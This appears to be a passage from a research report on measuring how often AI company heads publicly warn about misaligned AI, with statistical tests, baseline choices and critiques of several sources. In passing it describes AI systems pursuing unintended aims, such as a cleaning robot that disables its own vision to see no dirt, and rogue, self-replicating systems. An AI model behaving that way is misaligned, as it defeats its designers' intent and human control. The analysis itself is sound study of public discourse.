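Once the statements are collected and coded, the last step is to compare the rate of misalignment statements from year to year. No published study appears to have done this for the heads of AI companies. Anthis and colleagues describe examples of research on AI discourse, but these cover newspapers and academic journals, not executives. One, by Fast and Horvitz, found growing concern about losing control of AI in 30 years of New York Times coverage.

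*Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of what the world's largest companies say publicly about AI risks, estimates that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledge no AI risk and reports that few mention misalignment. It covers businesses of every kind at a single point in time, so it can't show a trend.

The closest substitutes are a study of essays, a set of word counts from OpenAI's website, a campaign group's ratings and a journalist's collection of quotations.

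### How to tell a real fall from chance

Suppose an executive makes 12 misalignment statements in 60,000 words in one year and 9 in 90,000 words in a later year. The count falls by a quarter, but the rate halves, from 0.2 to 0.1 statements per 1,000 words. The number of words is the *denominator* of the rate.

With so few statements, luck could account for much of the difference. The usual check is a 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two rates, which is 0.5 here. Its width depends on the two counts:

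standard error of the ratio's logarithm = √(1/12 + 1/9) ≈ 0.44

Multiplying 0.44 by 1.96 gives 0.86, and e raised to that power is about 2.37. Dividing and multiplying 0.5 by 2.37 gives an interval from about 0.21 to 1.19. The data therefore fit anything from a fall of almost 80 percent to a rise of 19 percent. The interval includes 1, so the analyst cannot rule out no change.

The first year supplied 40 percent of the words, so if the rate never changed, about 8.4 of the 21 statements should come from that year. The chance of 12 or more coming from it would be about 8.5 percent, which is low but not low enough to rule out luck.

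Doubling the text from each year at the same rates (24 statements in 120,000 words and 18 in 180,000) narrows the interval to between 0.27 and 0.92, which excludes 1. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving, an analyst would need roughly 190,000 words from the first year and 285,000 from the second. Altman spoke about 6,550 words at the 2023 Senate hearing, so the first year alone would require as much text as 29 such hearings.

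Complete silence is hard to establish too. If an analyst finds no statements in a text, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit for the true rate at three divided by the number of words. An executive who makes no such statements in 30,000 words could still have a rate of 0.1 per 1,000, the same as the invented executive in his quieter year.

These intervals are also too narrow for real speech, because the formula assumes that statements occur independently. An interviewer who asks about loss of control may get four statements in five minutes and then none for two hours. If this clustering doubled the variance of the counts, the interval in the first example would widen to between 0.15 and 1.70. A better method is to repeatedly draw random samples of whole interviews from the collection and measure how much the ratio varies between samples.

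No such test can correct an unfair comparison. The ratio of Altman's use of risk-related words at his second Senate hearing to his use at the first is 0.19, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.45. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall that large, even allowing for some clustering, but the change of subject from regulating AI to beating China could.

### Fourteen essays by executives and investors

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) comes closest to a direct count. Pérez-Urbina looked for the doctrine, an excessive trust in technology to solve society's problems, by labelling individual sentences and counting the labels per 1,000 words. The sample was 14 essays, opinion articles and book chapters that seven AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025.

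Sentences that express the doctrine or dismiss concerns about AI raise a text's score. Sentences that contradict the doctrine, acknowledge a risk or propose a remedy other than technology lower it. Some labels carry double weight, so in a 2,000-word essay, six sentences predicting a utopia would add 6 points, while six acknowledging a risk would subtract 3. An author can therefore raise the score by adding optimism while keeping every warning.

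Scores rose over time for five of the seven authors, and both the highest and the lowest scores come from late 2023 onwards. This fits the common impression that executives became more upbeat, but several features of the sample weaken it as evidence of fewer warnings:

- Both of Altman's texts are from 2024, so his scores say nothing about a change since 2023.
- Hassabis and Musk are missing, because neither had published a written piece of at least 750 words that qualified.
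- Amodei's 2023 text is about Anthropic's policy for handling dangerous AI, and his 2024 text is *Machines of Loving Grace*, about AI's benefits. Their subjects alone could produce very different scores.
- When choosing two texts per author, Pérez-Urbina preferred different formats, such as a blog post and an opinion article. A difference between years may therefore be a difference between formats.

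Pérez-Urbina warns that audience, purpose and venue can affect the scores, and that a difference between two texts does not necessarily mean a change of conviction.

In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledges at least one risk, which counts against the idea of silence. The exception is a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. In all 13, the author then justifies the risk or presents it as manageable. But the labels do not separate misalignment from other concerns, so the risk could be anything from bias to a rogue system.

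### "Alignment" and "safe" on OpenAI's website

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted keywords in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They were mainly interested in the word "ethics", which they found in only 16 of the articles. Their yearly counts for two other words are more useful here. The count for "safe" includes "safety" and "safely".

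| Year | "alignment" | "safe" | "alignment" ÷ "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 30 | 0.07 |
| 2019 | 5 | 121 | 0.04 |
| 2020 | 4 | 27 | 0.15 |
| 2021 | 4 | 24 | 0.17 |
| 2022 | 57 | 64 | 0.89 |
| 2023 | 37 | 384 | 0.10 |
| 2024 | 40 | 687 | 0.06 |
| 2025, to July | 18 | 322 | 0.06 |

In 2022 OpenAI used "alignment" almost as often as "safe", but by 2024 it used "safe" about 17 times as often. This suggests that OpenAI began to write about safety more broadly, with making AI systems follow human intentions a smaller part of it. The phrases containing "safety" also suggest this. Wilfley and colleagues found that the word began to appear with risk, governance and organisational terms in 2023 and 2024, including in the name of a committee, and later in terms such as "safety testing".

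The fall in the ratio is much weaker evidence that OpenAI talked less about alignment, because most of the fall comes from the growth of "safe". From 2022 to 2023 the count for "safe" rose sixfold, while the count for "alignment" dropped by about a third.

The timing also conflicts with the usual claim that executives warned most in 2023 and less afterwards. Nearly all of the fall came between 2022 and 2023. Between 2023 and 2024, "alignment" rose slightly, from 37 to 40.

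The starting year matters even more. The ratio never exceeded 0.17 in the four years before 2022, so the 2022 ratio was unusually high. If the comparison starts in 2019 instead, the ratio rises slightly by 2025, from 0.04 to 0.06.

A larger problem is that Wilfley and colleagues do not report how many words OpenAI published each year. Uses of "alignment" fell by 30 percent between 2022 and 2024. If OpenAI published three times as much text in 2024, the rate per word fell by 77 percent. If it published 30 percent less, the rate did not change. If it published the same amount in both years, the interval for the ratio of the 2024 rate to the 2022 rate would run from 0.47 to 1.05, so chance could still explain the fall.

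The 2025 figures cover only seven months. At the same pace, "alignment" would reach about 31 by December, which is fewer than in 2024 but more than half as many. Dividing by "safe" avoids this problem because both counts stop in July. Raw counts from unfinished years can show a false decline. For example, Jaworski and Sutton found 643 UK annual reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025 and 339 in their partial data for 2026, but they think the share of reports mentioning it is still rising.

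"Alignment" is also a technical word. It appears, for example, in "deliberative alignment", a training method in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. An article announcing such a method may use the word many times without giving any warning. Counts of "policy", another keyword in the study, can mislead in a similar way. The word appeared 143 times in 2017, when it mostly meant the rule by which a learning program chooses its actions, and 122 times in 2024, when it more often referred to governance.

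OpenAI also relabelled some pages after publishing them. Its 2023 article *Planning for AGI and beyond* originally had the tag "Safety & Alignment" and now has only "Safety". This does not affect the word counts, which come from the articles' text. But anyone who used today's tags to find articles about alignment would miss that one, and might underestimate how much OpenAI wrote about the subject in 2023.

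Finally, these are OpenAI's articles, not its executives' speech, so they leave out Altman's interviews, Senate testimony and personal blog. They may also miss some of the company's own writing about alignment, since Wilfley and colleagues note that the word has recently become more prominent in its research papers.

### How the Future of Life Institute rates the companies

The Future of Life Institute assesses AI companies' safety practices about twice a year. One of its indicators is how openly a company and its leaders discuss catastrophic risks from AI, judged by how often, how specifically and how prominently they do so. The evidence includes blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements, but not technical papers.

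For each company, the Future of Life Institute gives a short verdict on this indicator and a list of quotations, but no separate score. Outside reviewers then grade a wider category, "information sharing", which includes the indicator. The table compares the July 2025 and July 2026 editions of the institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | Verdict on risk communication, July 2025 | Verdict, July 2026 | Information-sharing grade, 2025 → 2026 |
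|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular and proactive | Among the most consistent; warnings have sharpened | A- → B+ |
| OpenAI | Sometimes discusses extreme risks | Unchanged | B → B- |
| Google DeepMind | Leaders regularly discuss them in interviews | Unchanged | B → B- |
| xAI | Company does not; Musk has a record of doing so | Unchanged | C+ → D |
| Meta | Rarely discusses them | Historically muted, with growing emphasis | D → D+ |

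By these verdicts, none of the five companies became quieter that year, and Anthropic and Meta became more outspoken. Grades still fell for four of the five, including Anthropic, whose warnings the institute thought had become sharper. A reader who saw only the grades could wrongly conclude that the companies were talking less about risk.

The grades also cover much besides what executives say. In the 2026 edition, the category has ten indicators, including whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot and whether it answered the institute's own survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, xAI did not answer the survey. This may have lowered its grade. Another indicator is whether leaders endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence that was issued in October 2025, after the first set of grades. Each of the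 seven reviewers also decides how much weight to give each indicator.

Axios notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the extinction statement of May 2023, and the institute lists executives' signatures on that statement as evidence. People who worry about the danger may be good at recognising a serious warning, but they may also be quick to notice when an executive sounds less worried than they are.

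The verdicts are a poor measure of change because the institute carries old quotations forward. Musk's entry for 2026 still includes his 2014 remark about the "biggest existential threat". An executive could stop mentioning the subject and still keep much of his record for years.

But people who leave a company can drop out of the record. After Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025, the institute removed his statement dismissing existential risk, so Meta's entry became less dismissive without anyone at the company changing their mind.

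In its July 2026 verdict on OpenAI, the institute repeated word for word its earlier judgement that Altman had become "slightly more optimistic". However, its new evidence included an OpenAI proposal for "containment playbooks" to deal with rogue, self-replicating AI systems. The proposal is clearly about loss of control, although it is company text and not Altman's speech. The 2026 edition's evidence ends on 3 June, so it does not cover the warnings of that autumn.

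### Why a wrong date matters

Some dates in the institute's record are wrong. The three editions published from July 2025 to July 2026 all quote Hassabis as saying that people must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. They label the remark "Guardian, 2024", but the link leads to an article from October 2023. *AI Industry Leaders*, a list of quotations published by the campaign group ControlAI, gives the correct date.

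The error is only a few months, but it matters here because it moves the remark from one side of the end of 2023 to the other. Apart from his signature on the extinction statement, the 2026 edition lists nothing by Hassabis from 2023 and only this remark from 2024. The list as published would suggest that he began to speak up in 2024, and correcting the date would suggest that he stopped. Neither is right, because in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute had also linked to a 2023 interview and a 2024 podcast, which it left out of later editions.

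Other labels are also wrong. The institute dates the article containing Pichai's remark that the biggest risk could be "missing out" to 2024, but it appeared in February 2025. It dates the article containing Musk's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of going bad to 2025, but that one appeared in October 2024. Altman's 2015 joke about the end of the world is labeled 2024, the date of the page the institute cites for it. The text next to the joke gives the right year, but software that collected only the labels would date the joke nine years too late.

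The headings can mislead about dates too. The 2026 edition lists OpenAI's November 2025 text under "Recap from Summer 2025". With so few quotations per person, an analyst should open every link and record the date the executive spoke.

### Lovely's collection of quotations

Garrison Lovely's compilation of technology executives' statements is a valuable source for a count. Lovely often quotes the interviewer's question along with the answer, so a coder can separate prompted statements from volunteered ones. He also includes dismissals of the risk, whereas ControlAI's list consists mainly of warnings, so a coder can't use it to see that an executive has begun to give reassuring answers.

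As a sample, though, the compilation has serious gaps. Lovely asked readers to send in anything he had missed, and credits several of them for finds. Without a record of the interviews he searched, nobody can calculate a rate.

Coverage is also very uneven. The entries for Altman come from 2015, 2023 and 2024. Zuckerberg has one quotation from 2016 and one from 2024. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has two, both from 2023, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia appears only in a magazine profile from November 2023. Nadella and Huang have no entries from later years to compare with these.

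Nadella's two quotations show that an executive's apparent view can depend on which remark a collector finds. In February 2023, when an interviewer asked about AI going wrong in a way that was "lights out for humanity", he said that "runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem". That is a misalignment statement even under the strict definition. In June he told WIRED that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". He was answering a different question, since WIRED had asked only whether superintelligence would arrive. But if Lovely had found only one of these remarks, Nadella would look either worried or unconcerned in 2023, depending on which one it was.

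The most informative pair of statements is from Amodei, because both interviewers asked him essentially the same question about his "p(doom)", or probability of catastrophe. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent, counting "something going wrong with the model itself" as well as misuse and conflict. In November 2024 he said he had never liked the term, and that people should measure risks as they come up while getting the economic benefits. He added that slowing down was "the last thing we wanna do".

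The two answers to a direct question do differ, but the second exchange came from a reader's tip, and people are more likely to send in a surprising answer than a familiar one. To find out whether the second answer was typical of Amodei in 2024, someone would have to collect every interview from that year in which he was asked for his estimate.

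## Setting a baseline: the years before ChatGPT and the peak of 2023

Amodei gave both of those answers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they can't show how he talked about catastrophe before most people took an interest in AI. The earlier record is hard to use as a baseline because executives talked about the risk a lot in some years, and there appears to be no published count for a long stretch of the period.

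### Warnings from 2011 to 2017

Some of the people who later led the main AI companies had talked publicly about dangerous AI long before ChatGPT. The table lists some of their best-known remarks.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Words | Names misalignment or loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, to readers of an online forum | "decided to get rid of us" | Yes, as a possibility |
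| 2 August 2014 | Musk, to his Twitter followers | "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" | No |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk, at an aerospace symposium at MIT | "he's sure he can control the demon" | Yes, by analogy |
| February 2015 | Altman, to readers of his blog | "it simply doesn't care about us much either way" | Yes |
| June 2015 | Altman, at a conference held by Airbnb | "lead to the end of the world" | No |
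| About 2015 | Hassabis, to the BBC's audience | "something you might have missed" | Implied |
| August 2016 | Amodei, to podcast listeners | "the objective function was the wrong objective function" | Yes, mostly in everyday failures |
| January 2017 | Musk, Hassabis and hundreds of others, in a public list of principles | "strict safety and control measures" | Implied |
| 15 July 2017 | Musk, to US state governors | "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" | No |

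In answer to written questions about "badly done AI", Legg put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He also called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second.

In 2014 Musk said that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon". The remark is usually quoted without its ending, in which he described a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon, and said that it "doesn't work out". The ending identifies the danger as loss of control, which the opening leaves unspecified.

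Musk also volunteered the remark without being asked about danger. According to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, an audience member had asked whether he planned to enter the field, what he thought of AI in general and whether it was "ready for primetime". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that he was so absorbed in his answer that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself.

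His 2017 speech to the governors sounds just as alarming but contains less about misaligned AI. In e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asks whether robots will take everybody's jobs, and Musk brings up the survival of civilization without being asked about it. He imagines "robots going down the street killing people", but doesn't say whether they are disobeying anyone. Later he mentions "the scariest problem to me" right after saying robots will do everything better than people, so he may have meant unemployment.

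Hassabis was much calmer. TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers* quotes him, probably in early 2015, as saying that any technology people needed to worry about was "many, many decades away". In the BBC's *Google's Demis Hassabis*, probably from the same year, he called the concerns "valid" but said it was much too early for regulation. The BBC's headline is about misuse, but Hassabis said he worried more about "unintended things" than about people deliberately building systems to control weapons, so an analyst who coded only the headline would put him in the wrong category.

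The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came from a conference at Asilomar in California in January 2017. It contains 23 principles, on subjects from privacy to an arms race in autonomous weapons. One is that the goals of highly autonomous AI systems should "align with human values". Another is that systems that improve or copy themselves should be under strict controls. Both imply a danger of misalignment without stating it, so they count only under the broad definition.

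Musk and Hassabis were among more than 800 people who had endorsed the principles by the time GeekWire reported their release that month. The Future of Life Institute's own page dates the principles to 11 August 2017, which would place the signatures more than six months too late. The discussion at the conference is a better source for what the signatories thought. The institute's published programme includes a three-hour session on superintelligence with a talk by Legg and a panel including Musk and Hassabis, and the institute posted a video of it.

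### Amodei's cleaning robot

Amodei's early statements raise a different problem for a baseline because he made them as a researcher, before he was an executive. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published in June 2016, examined accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by AI systems. Two months later, Amodei explained the paper in a podcast that Conn (2016) published for the Future of Life Institute.

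His main example was a cleaning robot that earns points for moving a box across a room. Its designers never mentioned the vase in its path, so it loses no points for knocking the vase over. Another robot, rewarded for seeing no dirt, might turn off its own vision. Both robots pursue aims their designers did not intend, so an explanation like this counts as a misalignment statement even under the strict definition.

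By that measure, few executives have ever talked about misalignment as much as Amodei did in this one interview. But people who complain that the warnings stopped mean warnings of catastrophe, and he was talking about accidents like broken vases. Amodei had read the writers who warned about AI smarter than people and found them "quite thought provoking". He still thought it important for researchers to stick "for now" to scenarios involving systems like those that already existed, though he added that the stakes would rise as AI became more powerful. A comparison of 2016 with 2023 therefore needs the separate mark for severity, because without it Amodei might seem to have become less worried about misalignment just as he began to warn of catastrophe.

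Mislabeled speakers in the transcript can also cause errors. The transcript merges the host's question about the dirt-avoiding robot with what is evidently Amodei's answer and puts both under the host's name. It attributes another of Amodei's answers to "DS", although nobody with those initials took part. Software that counted statements by speaker would miss some of his clearest explanations.

In July 2017 Amodei still linked safety with current engineering. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a visitor's notes on a talk with him, describes him as concerned about AI risk and reports his view that the most valuable safety research also helps solve current problems. The notes are useful background, but they are in the visitor's words and shouldn't count as a public statement by Amodei. That month he also gave a long interview, 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change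 the world* (2017), to an audience that included people considering careers in AI safety. Such listeners want to hear about risks, so the interview would be a poor match for one on business television in 2025.

### Who was an AI executive in 2015?

In early 2015, Hassabis was the only one of the four men at the centre of the usual claim who was running an AI company. He led DeepMind, by then part of Google, and was the most reassuring of the four. Altman headed Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX and had invested in DeepMind, and Amodei was a researcher.

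A panel of named people would therefore begin with some very strong warnings from Altman and Musk, while a panel of whoever led AI companies at the time would begin with Hassabis saying that the danger was decades away. Even if every statement were coded correctly, the first panel could show a decline by 2025 and the second a rise.

The difference may also reflect what the speakers had to lose. When Altman wrote his essay, he had no AI product to sell. If running an AI company discourages people from giving warnings, his should have become rarer after OpenAI's launch in December 2015, or at the latest once it had customers, rather than suddenly in 2024. His statements between 2015 and 2024 are therefore important evidence.

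OpenAI's launch announcement was more cheerful than the essay. As quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), it promised to benefit humanity "as a whole" and to spread AI as widely as possible. The post responded with a parable about sending every household instructions for a home-made nuclear bomb that is likely to explode on the workbench if built wrongly. It argued that sharing AI widely protects against a monopoly but makes it more likely that someone builds a system nobody can control.

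### Altman from 2016 to 2022

Altman's two famous remarks of 2015 may not be typical of what he said before ChatGPT, because prominent people were unusually vocal about the dangers of AI around that time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book on how AI might escape human control, in 2014. Musk recommended it in his tweet about nuclear weapons, and Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could "end mankind".

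In January 2015 Musk and the three co-founders of DeepMind signed a letter asking for more research on making AI safe and beneficial, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Hassabis was responding to concerns that Musk and Hawking had raised when he spoke to the BBC. These statements were therefore partly reactions to one another and to one book, much as the statements of 2023 were reactions to ChatGPT.

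Altman's essays from the following years are mixed evidence. In *The Merge*, a blog post from December 2017, he argued that people and machines would come into conflict if both wanted to be the dominant species, and that merging them was probably the best outcome. That is close to a misalignment statement, though few people remember him warning about anything that year. *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay from March 2021, is about how to tax companies and land so that everyone shares the wealth AI creates, which makes it a better candidate for a text that doesn't raise misalignment.

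Altman's interviews from the period covered varied subjects. In January 2019 he talked to the economist Tyler Cowen in front of an audience in San Francisco. The interview was published by Conversations with Tyler as *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*, and its summary mentions AGI alongside venture capital, nuclear energy and Napoleon. Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman* comes from a conference on large-scale computing and opens with a question about whether companies need more data or more computing power. Full transcripts of both are available, so an analyst can code what Altman said and which questions prompted it.

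Two essays and two interviews are far too few to show whether executives warned steadily or stayed silent over these seven years. Until someone codes a fuller set of statements, most of these years should be recorded as missing, not zero. Entering zeros would make the average for the period before ChatGPT too low, and almost any amount of talk in 2025 would then look like an increase. Using 2015 alone would probably make the baseline too high.

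The small amount of text from 2015 makes this worse. *Machine intelligence, part 1* is about 1,000 words and contains at least three passages about AI systems harming people while pursuing their own goals or getting out of control. That is a rate of about 3 per 1,000 words, 15 times that of the invented executive who made 12 statements in 60,000 words. An analyst should pool the statements and words from several years before calculating a rate, so that a short essay doesn't count as much as a year of interviews.

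### The events of 2023

In 2023 one occasion for talking about AI risk followed another. The main ones were these:

| Date | Event | Who decided that it would happen |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | OpenAI publishes Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* | OpenAI |
| 22 March | Letter asking for a six-month pause, signed by Musk | Future of Life Institute |
| 16 May | Altman testifies to the Senate | A Senate subcommittee |
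| 22 May | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever publish *Governance of superintelligence* | OpenAI |
| 30 May | Statement on extinction risk, signed by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | Center for AI Safety |
| 5 July | Leike and Sutskever announce a research team on controlling superintelligence | OpenAI |
| 12 July | Musk launches xAI | Musk |
| 25 July | Amodei testifies to the Senate | A Senate subcommittee |
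| 1–2 November | Summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park | The UK government |

Three of the nine fell within two weeks in May. An executive who attended or signed everything he was offered could have made most of his warnings for the year in a few weeks, without talking any differently the rest of the time.

An analyst can count a statement as tied to an event if the executive made it at, or signed it for, an occasion that someone else organised. This covers statements from the Senate hearings, the letters and the summit. It excludes ordinary interviews and texts the company published when it chose, such as OpenAI's posts and the launch of xAI. It also excludes Altman's "lights out" answer and a rare magazine interview that Hassabis gave in January to urge caution, both of which came before the first open letter.

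In the small count of ten quotations, the broad total for 2023 is four if each signature is counted separately. Leaving out statements tied to events cuts it to one.

However, the most explicit talk of misalignment in 2023 came from outside these events. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published on its own initiative, Altman wrote that a "misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world". OpenAI admitted in July that nobody had a way to prevent superintelligent AI from "going rogue", though none of the four executives wrote the announcement. Neither Altman's spoken Senate testimony nor the extinction statement counts under the strict definition, so removing statements tied to events would lower his broad count much more than his strict one.

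The pause letter shows how much a statement's wording affects who appears in the count. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter's 1,100 signatories, including Musk, had raised the possibility that AI systems were already on a path to superintelligence that could threaten civilization. Many company leaders "sat out" the March letter (Fortune, 2023) but signed the extinction statement in May. This does not show that they had become more worried, because the second statement did not call for a pause.

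Event-tied statements are still real statements. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed voluntarily, and an executive who signed in 2023 but refused to sign a similar text in 2025 would have changed his public behaviour. The best practice is to report the count with and without event-tied statements, and to apply the same rule to later years, which also have hearings and open letters.

### Why the highest year almost always looks like a turning point

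Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. Ordinary variation is enough to cause it. A student who gets her best mark of the year in March will probably do worse in April, even if she has learned more by then, because a best mark usually includes some luck.

The same thing happens to a count of warnings. Suppose an executive averages 10 statements a year about misaligned AI from 2015 to 2024, with only chance variation from year to year. The highest count in the first nine years will be about 15 on average, but the best forecast for the tenth year is still 10, a third lower. Although nothing about the executive has changed, the tenth year will fall below the earlier peak about 88 percent of the time.

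Often a high year carries over in part, because whatever made people ask about AI one year still interests them the next. The usual formula allows for this:

expected later count = average + r × (peak − average)

Here r is the correlation between the two years' counts, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly correlated). With an average of 10, a peak of 15 and r of 0.5, the expected count is 12.5. The expected count is below the peak unless r is 1.

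People who say that executives went quiet chose 2023 as their starting point because the warnings were most memorable that year. A decline after such a year is to be expected, so it is weak evidence that executives withdrew from the subject. A fall below the average of earlier years would be much stronger evidence.

An analyst who instead takes the quietest year before ChatGPT as the baseline will make the opposite mistake, almost always finding that executives now talk about misaligned AI more than they used to.

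One partial remedy is to choose the peak year with one set of sources and measure it with another. For example, an analyst could find the year with the most warnings in news reports, then calculate that year's rate from full transcripts of unrelated interviews. Random variation that raised the first count would be unlikely to raise the second. This does not help if the year was high for a real but temporary reason, such as a run of hearings and open letters, because that would affect both sets.

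### Three baselines for one invented series

The following invented figures are for an executive who speaks 100,000 public words in each year shown.

| Year | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment statements | 12 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 8 |

The executive made 8 statements in 2025. Whether that is many or few depends on the comparison:

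| Baseline | Statements per year | Change by 2025 | 95 percent interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12 | Down 33 percent | 0.27 to 1.63 |
| Average of 2015 to 2022 | 5 | Up 60 percent | 0.75 to 3.42 |
| 2023 | 20 | Down 60 percent | 0.18 to 0.91 |

Working from the same 8 statements, someone who used 2015 as the baseline would report a moderate decline, someone who used the eight-year average would report an increase, and someone who used 2023 would report a collapse.

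Only the last interval excludes 1, so the fall from 2023 is the only change that is unlikely to be due to chance. Twenty statements is also far too many to be a chance result from an average of 5. The 2023 peak was therefore real, and the executive did say less about the danger afterwards. This doesn't show that he said less than he did before 2023, and the comparison with the average suggests that, if anything, he said more.

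Even the average depends on a single year with a high count. Without 2015, it drops from 5 to 4, and the count for 2025 is double the baseline instead of 60 percent above it. The median, the middle value when the yearly counts are put in order, is 3.5 and would hardly change if the 2015 count had been twice as high. When a few years dominate the early record, an analyst should report the median alongside the average.

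Separating out statements from events that other people organised could change the conclusion again. Suppose 12 of the 20 statements in 2023 and 1 of the 8 in 2025 came from such events, which account for few of the executive's words. That leaves 8 statements in 2023 and 7 in 2025, which is almost no change.

The most useful way to track executives' warnings is to treat 2023 as a separate period and compare later years with both 2023 and the pooled years before ChatGPT. If later rates are below the 2023 rate but above the pre-ChatGPT average, warnings have declined from their peak, but executives have not stopped making them.

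### An exceptional burst or a larger audience?

AI executives may have talked about misaligned AI far more in 2023 than before, because a new product and a series of events pushed them to. Or they may have said what they had long believed, with a large public listening for the first time. Transcripts from 2016 to 2022, before ChatGPT became widely used, should contain few warnings per 1,000 words if executives' talk surged in 2023, and about as many as transcripts from 2023 if the main change was in the audience.

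Musk fits the second reading well. In 2023 he said there was a chance that AI would "go Terminator", as Fortune reported, which is much the same fear he expressed in his 2014 warning about a demon. Altman's warnings were not new either. The Independent's *What is superintelligence?* noted in 2023 that his latest warning echoed Bostrom's 2014 book, which Altman had praised in his 2015 essay.

The early audiences were much smaller, or at least paid much less attention. An archived copy of Altman's essay shows 174 responses, nearly all of them anonymous upvotes. Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* reported his joke about the end of the world under a headline about a bubble in start-up investment. Galef noted that in the same appearance Altman said he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were President Obama. That proposal would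 surely have led the news in May 2023. The joke reached its largest audience much later. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* describes people sharing it online as if it were a comment on today's AI.

The second reading fits Hassabis and Amodei less well, because their public statements changed as well as the size of their audience. Hassabis had called the danger decades away, but about eight years later he signed a statement on extinction. In 2016 Amodei wanted researchers to stay with present-day systems. By July 2023 he was sorting AI's dangers into short-, medium- and long-term risks at a business conference, according to Fortune (2023).

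Their private views may have changed less than their public statements. Altman ended the second part of his 2015 essay by thanking several people, "especially Dario", for reading drafts. Amodei clearly knew the argument that AI could cause human extinction long before he warned of catastrophe in public, though reading a draft doesn't prove he agreed with it. This is consistent with Hendrycks's description of the 2023 statement as a "coming-out".

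A third influence is progress in AI. In 2015 Altman thought superhuman AI was "probably still somewhat far away", and Legg had predicted in 2011 that studying the risks would remain a fringe pursuit until people expected human-level AI within their lifetimes. ChatGPT made that expectation common. An executive who had always believed very advanced AI would be dangerous could reasonably say so more often once he thought it was close.

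If nearness drove the warnings, they should have become more frequent in 2024 and 2025, because AI systems kept improving after 2023. The other two explanations don't predict this increase. A return to the level of 2016 to 2022 would be strong evidence against the nearness explanation, unless something else was making executives more reluctant to speak.

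## Each executive's record from 2023 to 2026, and how the end date changes the answer

AI systems kept improving in 2024 and 2025, but the four executives' warnings did not increase steadily over that time. Altman played down the danger and later warned about it again. Amodei kept describing it, though not in every essay. The records of Hassabis and Musk contain too little to show much change. In the autumn of 2026, all four supported slower development or firmer human control, so data ending in December 2024 would lead to a very different conclusion from data ending two years later.

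Quotations can show what each man was willing to say at a given time, but not how often he said it.

### Altman

Altman's answers to direct questions about an AI takeover became calmer during 2023 and 2024. In March 2023 he told Fridman there was some chance that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. A year later he told Fridman that losing control of AGI was not his top worry. In December 2024 a Fox News interviewer asked him what would happen if the tool "decides to take over". According to Lovely's transcription, Altman replied that the internet and society were already smarter than any one person, and that "I think we know how to deal with that".

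All three were replies to direct questions. The audience might explain part of the change, since an answer for television has to be shorter and simpler than one for an hours-long podcast.

That same month, at a New York Times conference, Altman said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". He said that many of the safety concerns "don't come at the AGI moment" but in the long stretch between AGI and superintelligence. A coder should not mark this as a dismissal, because Altman was saying the danger would come later, not denying it. If he meant it, his warnings should have resumed once he thought superintelligence was near.

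Altman's references to misaligned AI returned slowly. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on his blog on 10 June, Altman (2025) wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", but the essay is mostly reassuring. He proposed solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. His example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling by "exploiting something in your brain". He ended by hoping that the world would pass through superintelligence "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully".

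In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz complained that the plan for solving alignment was to "solve alignment". He also noted that social media feeds do what the companies running them want. The feeds are misaligned only from the user's point of view, and people can still switch them off. The passage is therefore a misalignment statement even under the strict definition, but of the mildest kind.

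In July 2025, Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that people might lose control of a superintelligent system. OpenAI published its recommendations that November without an executive's name on them, so crediting them to Altman would overstate the evidence that his warnings resumed in 2025.

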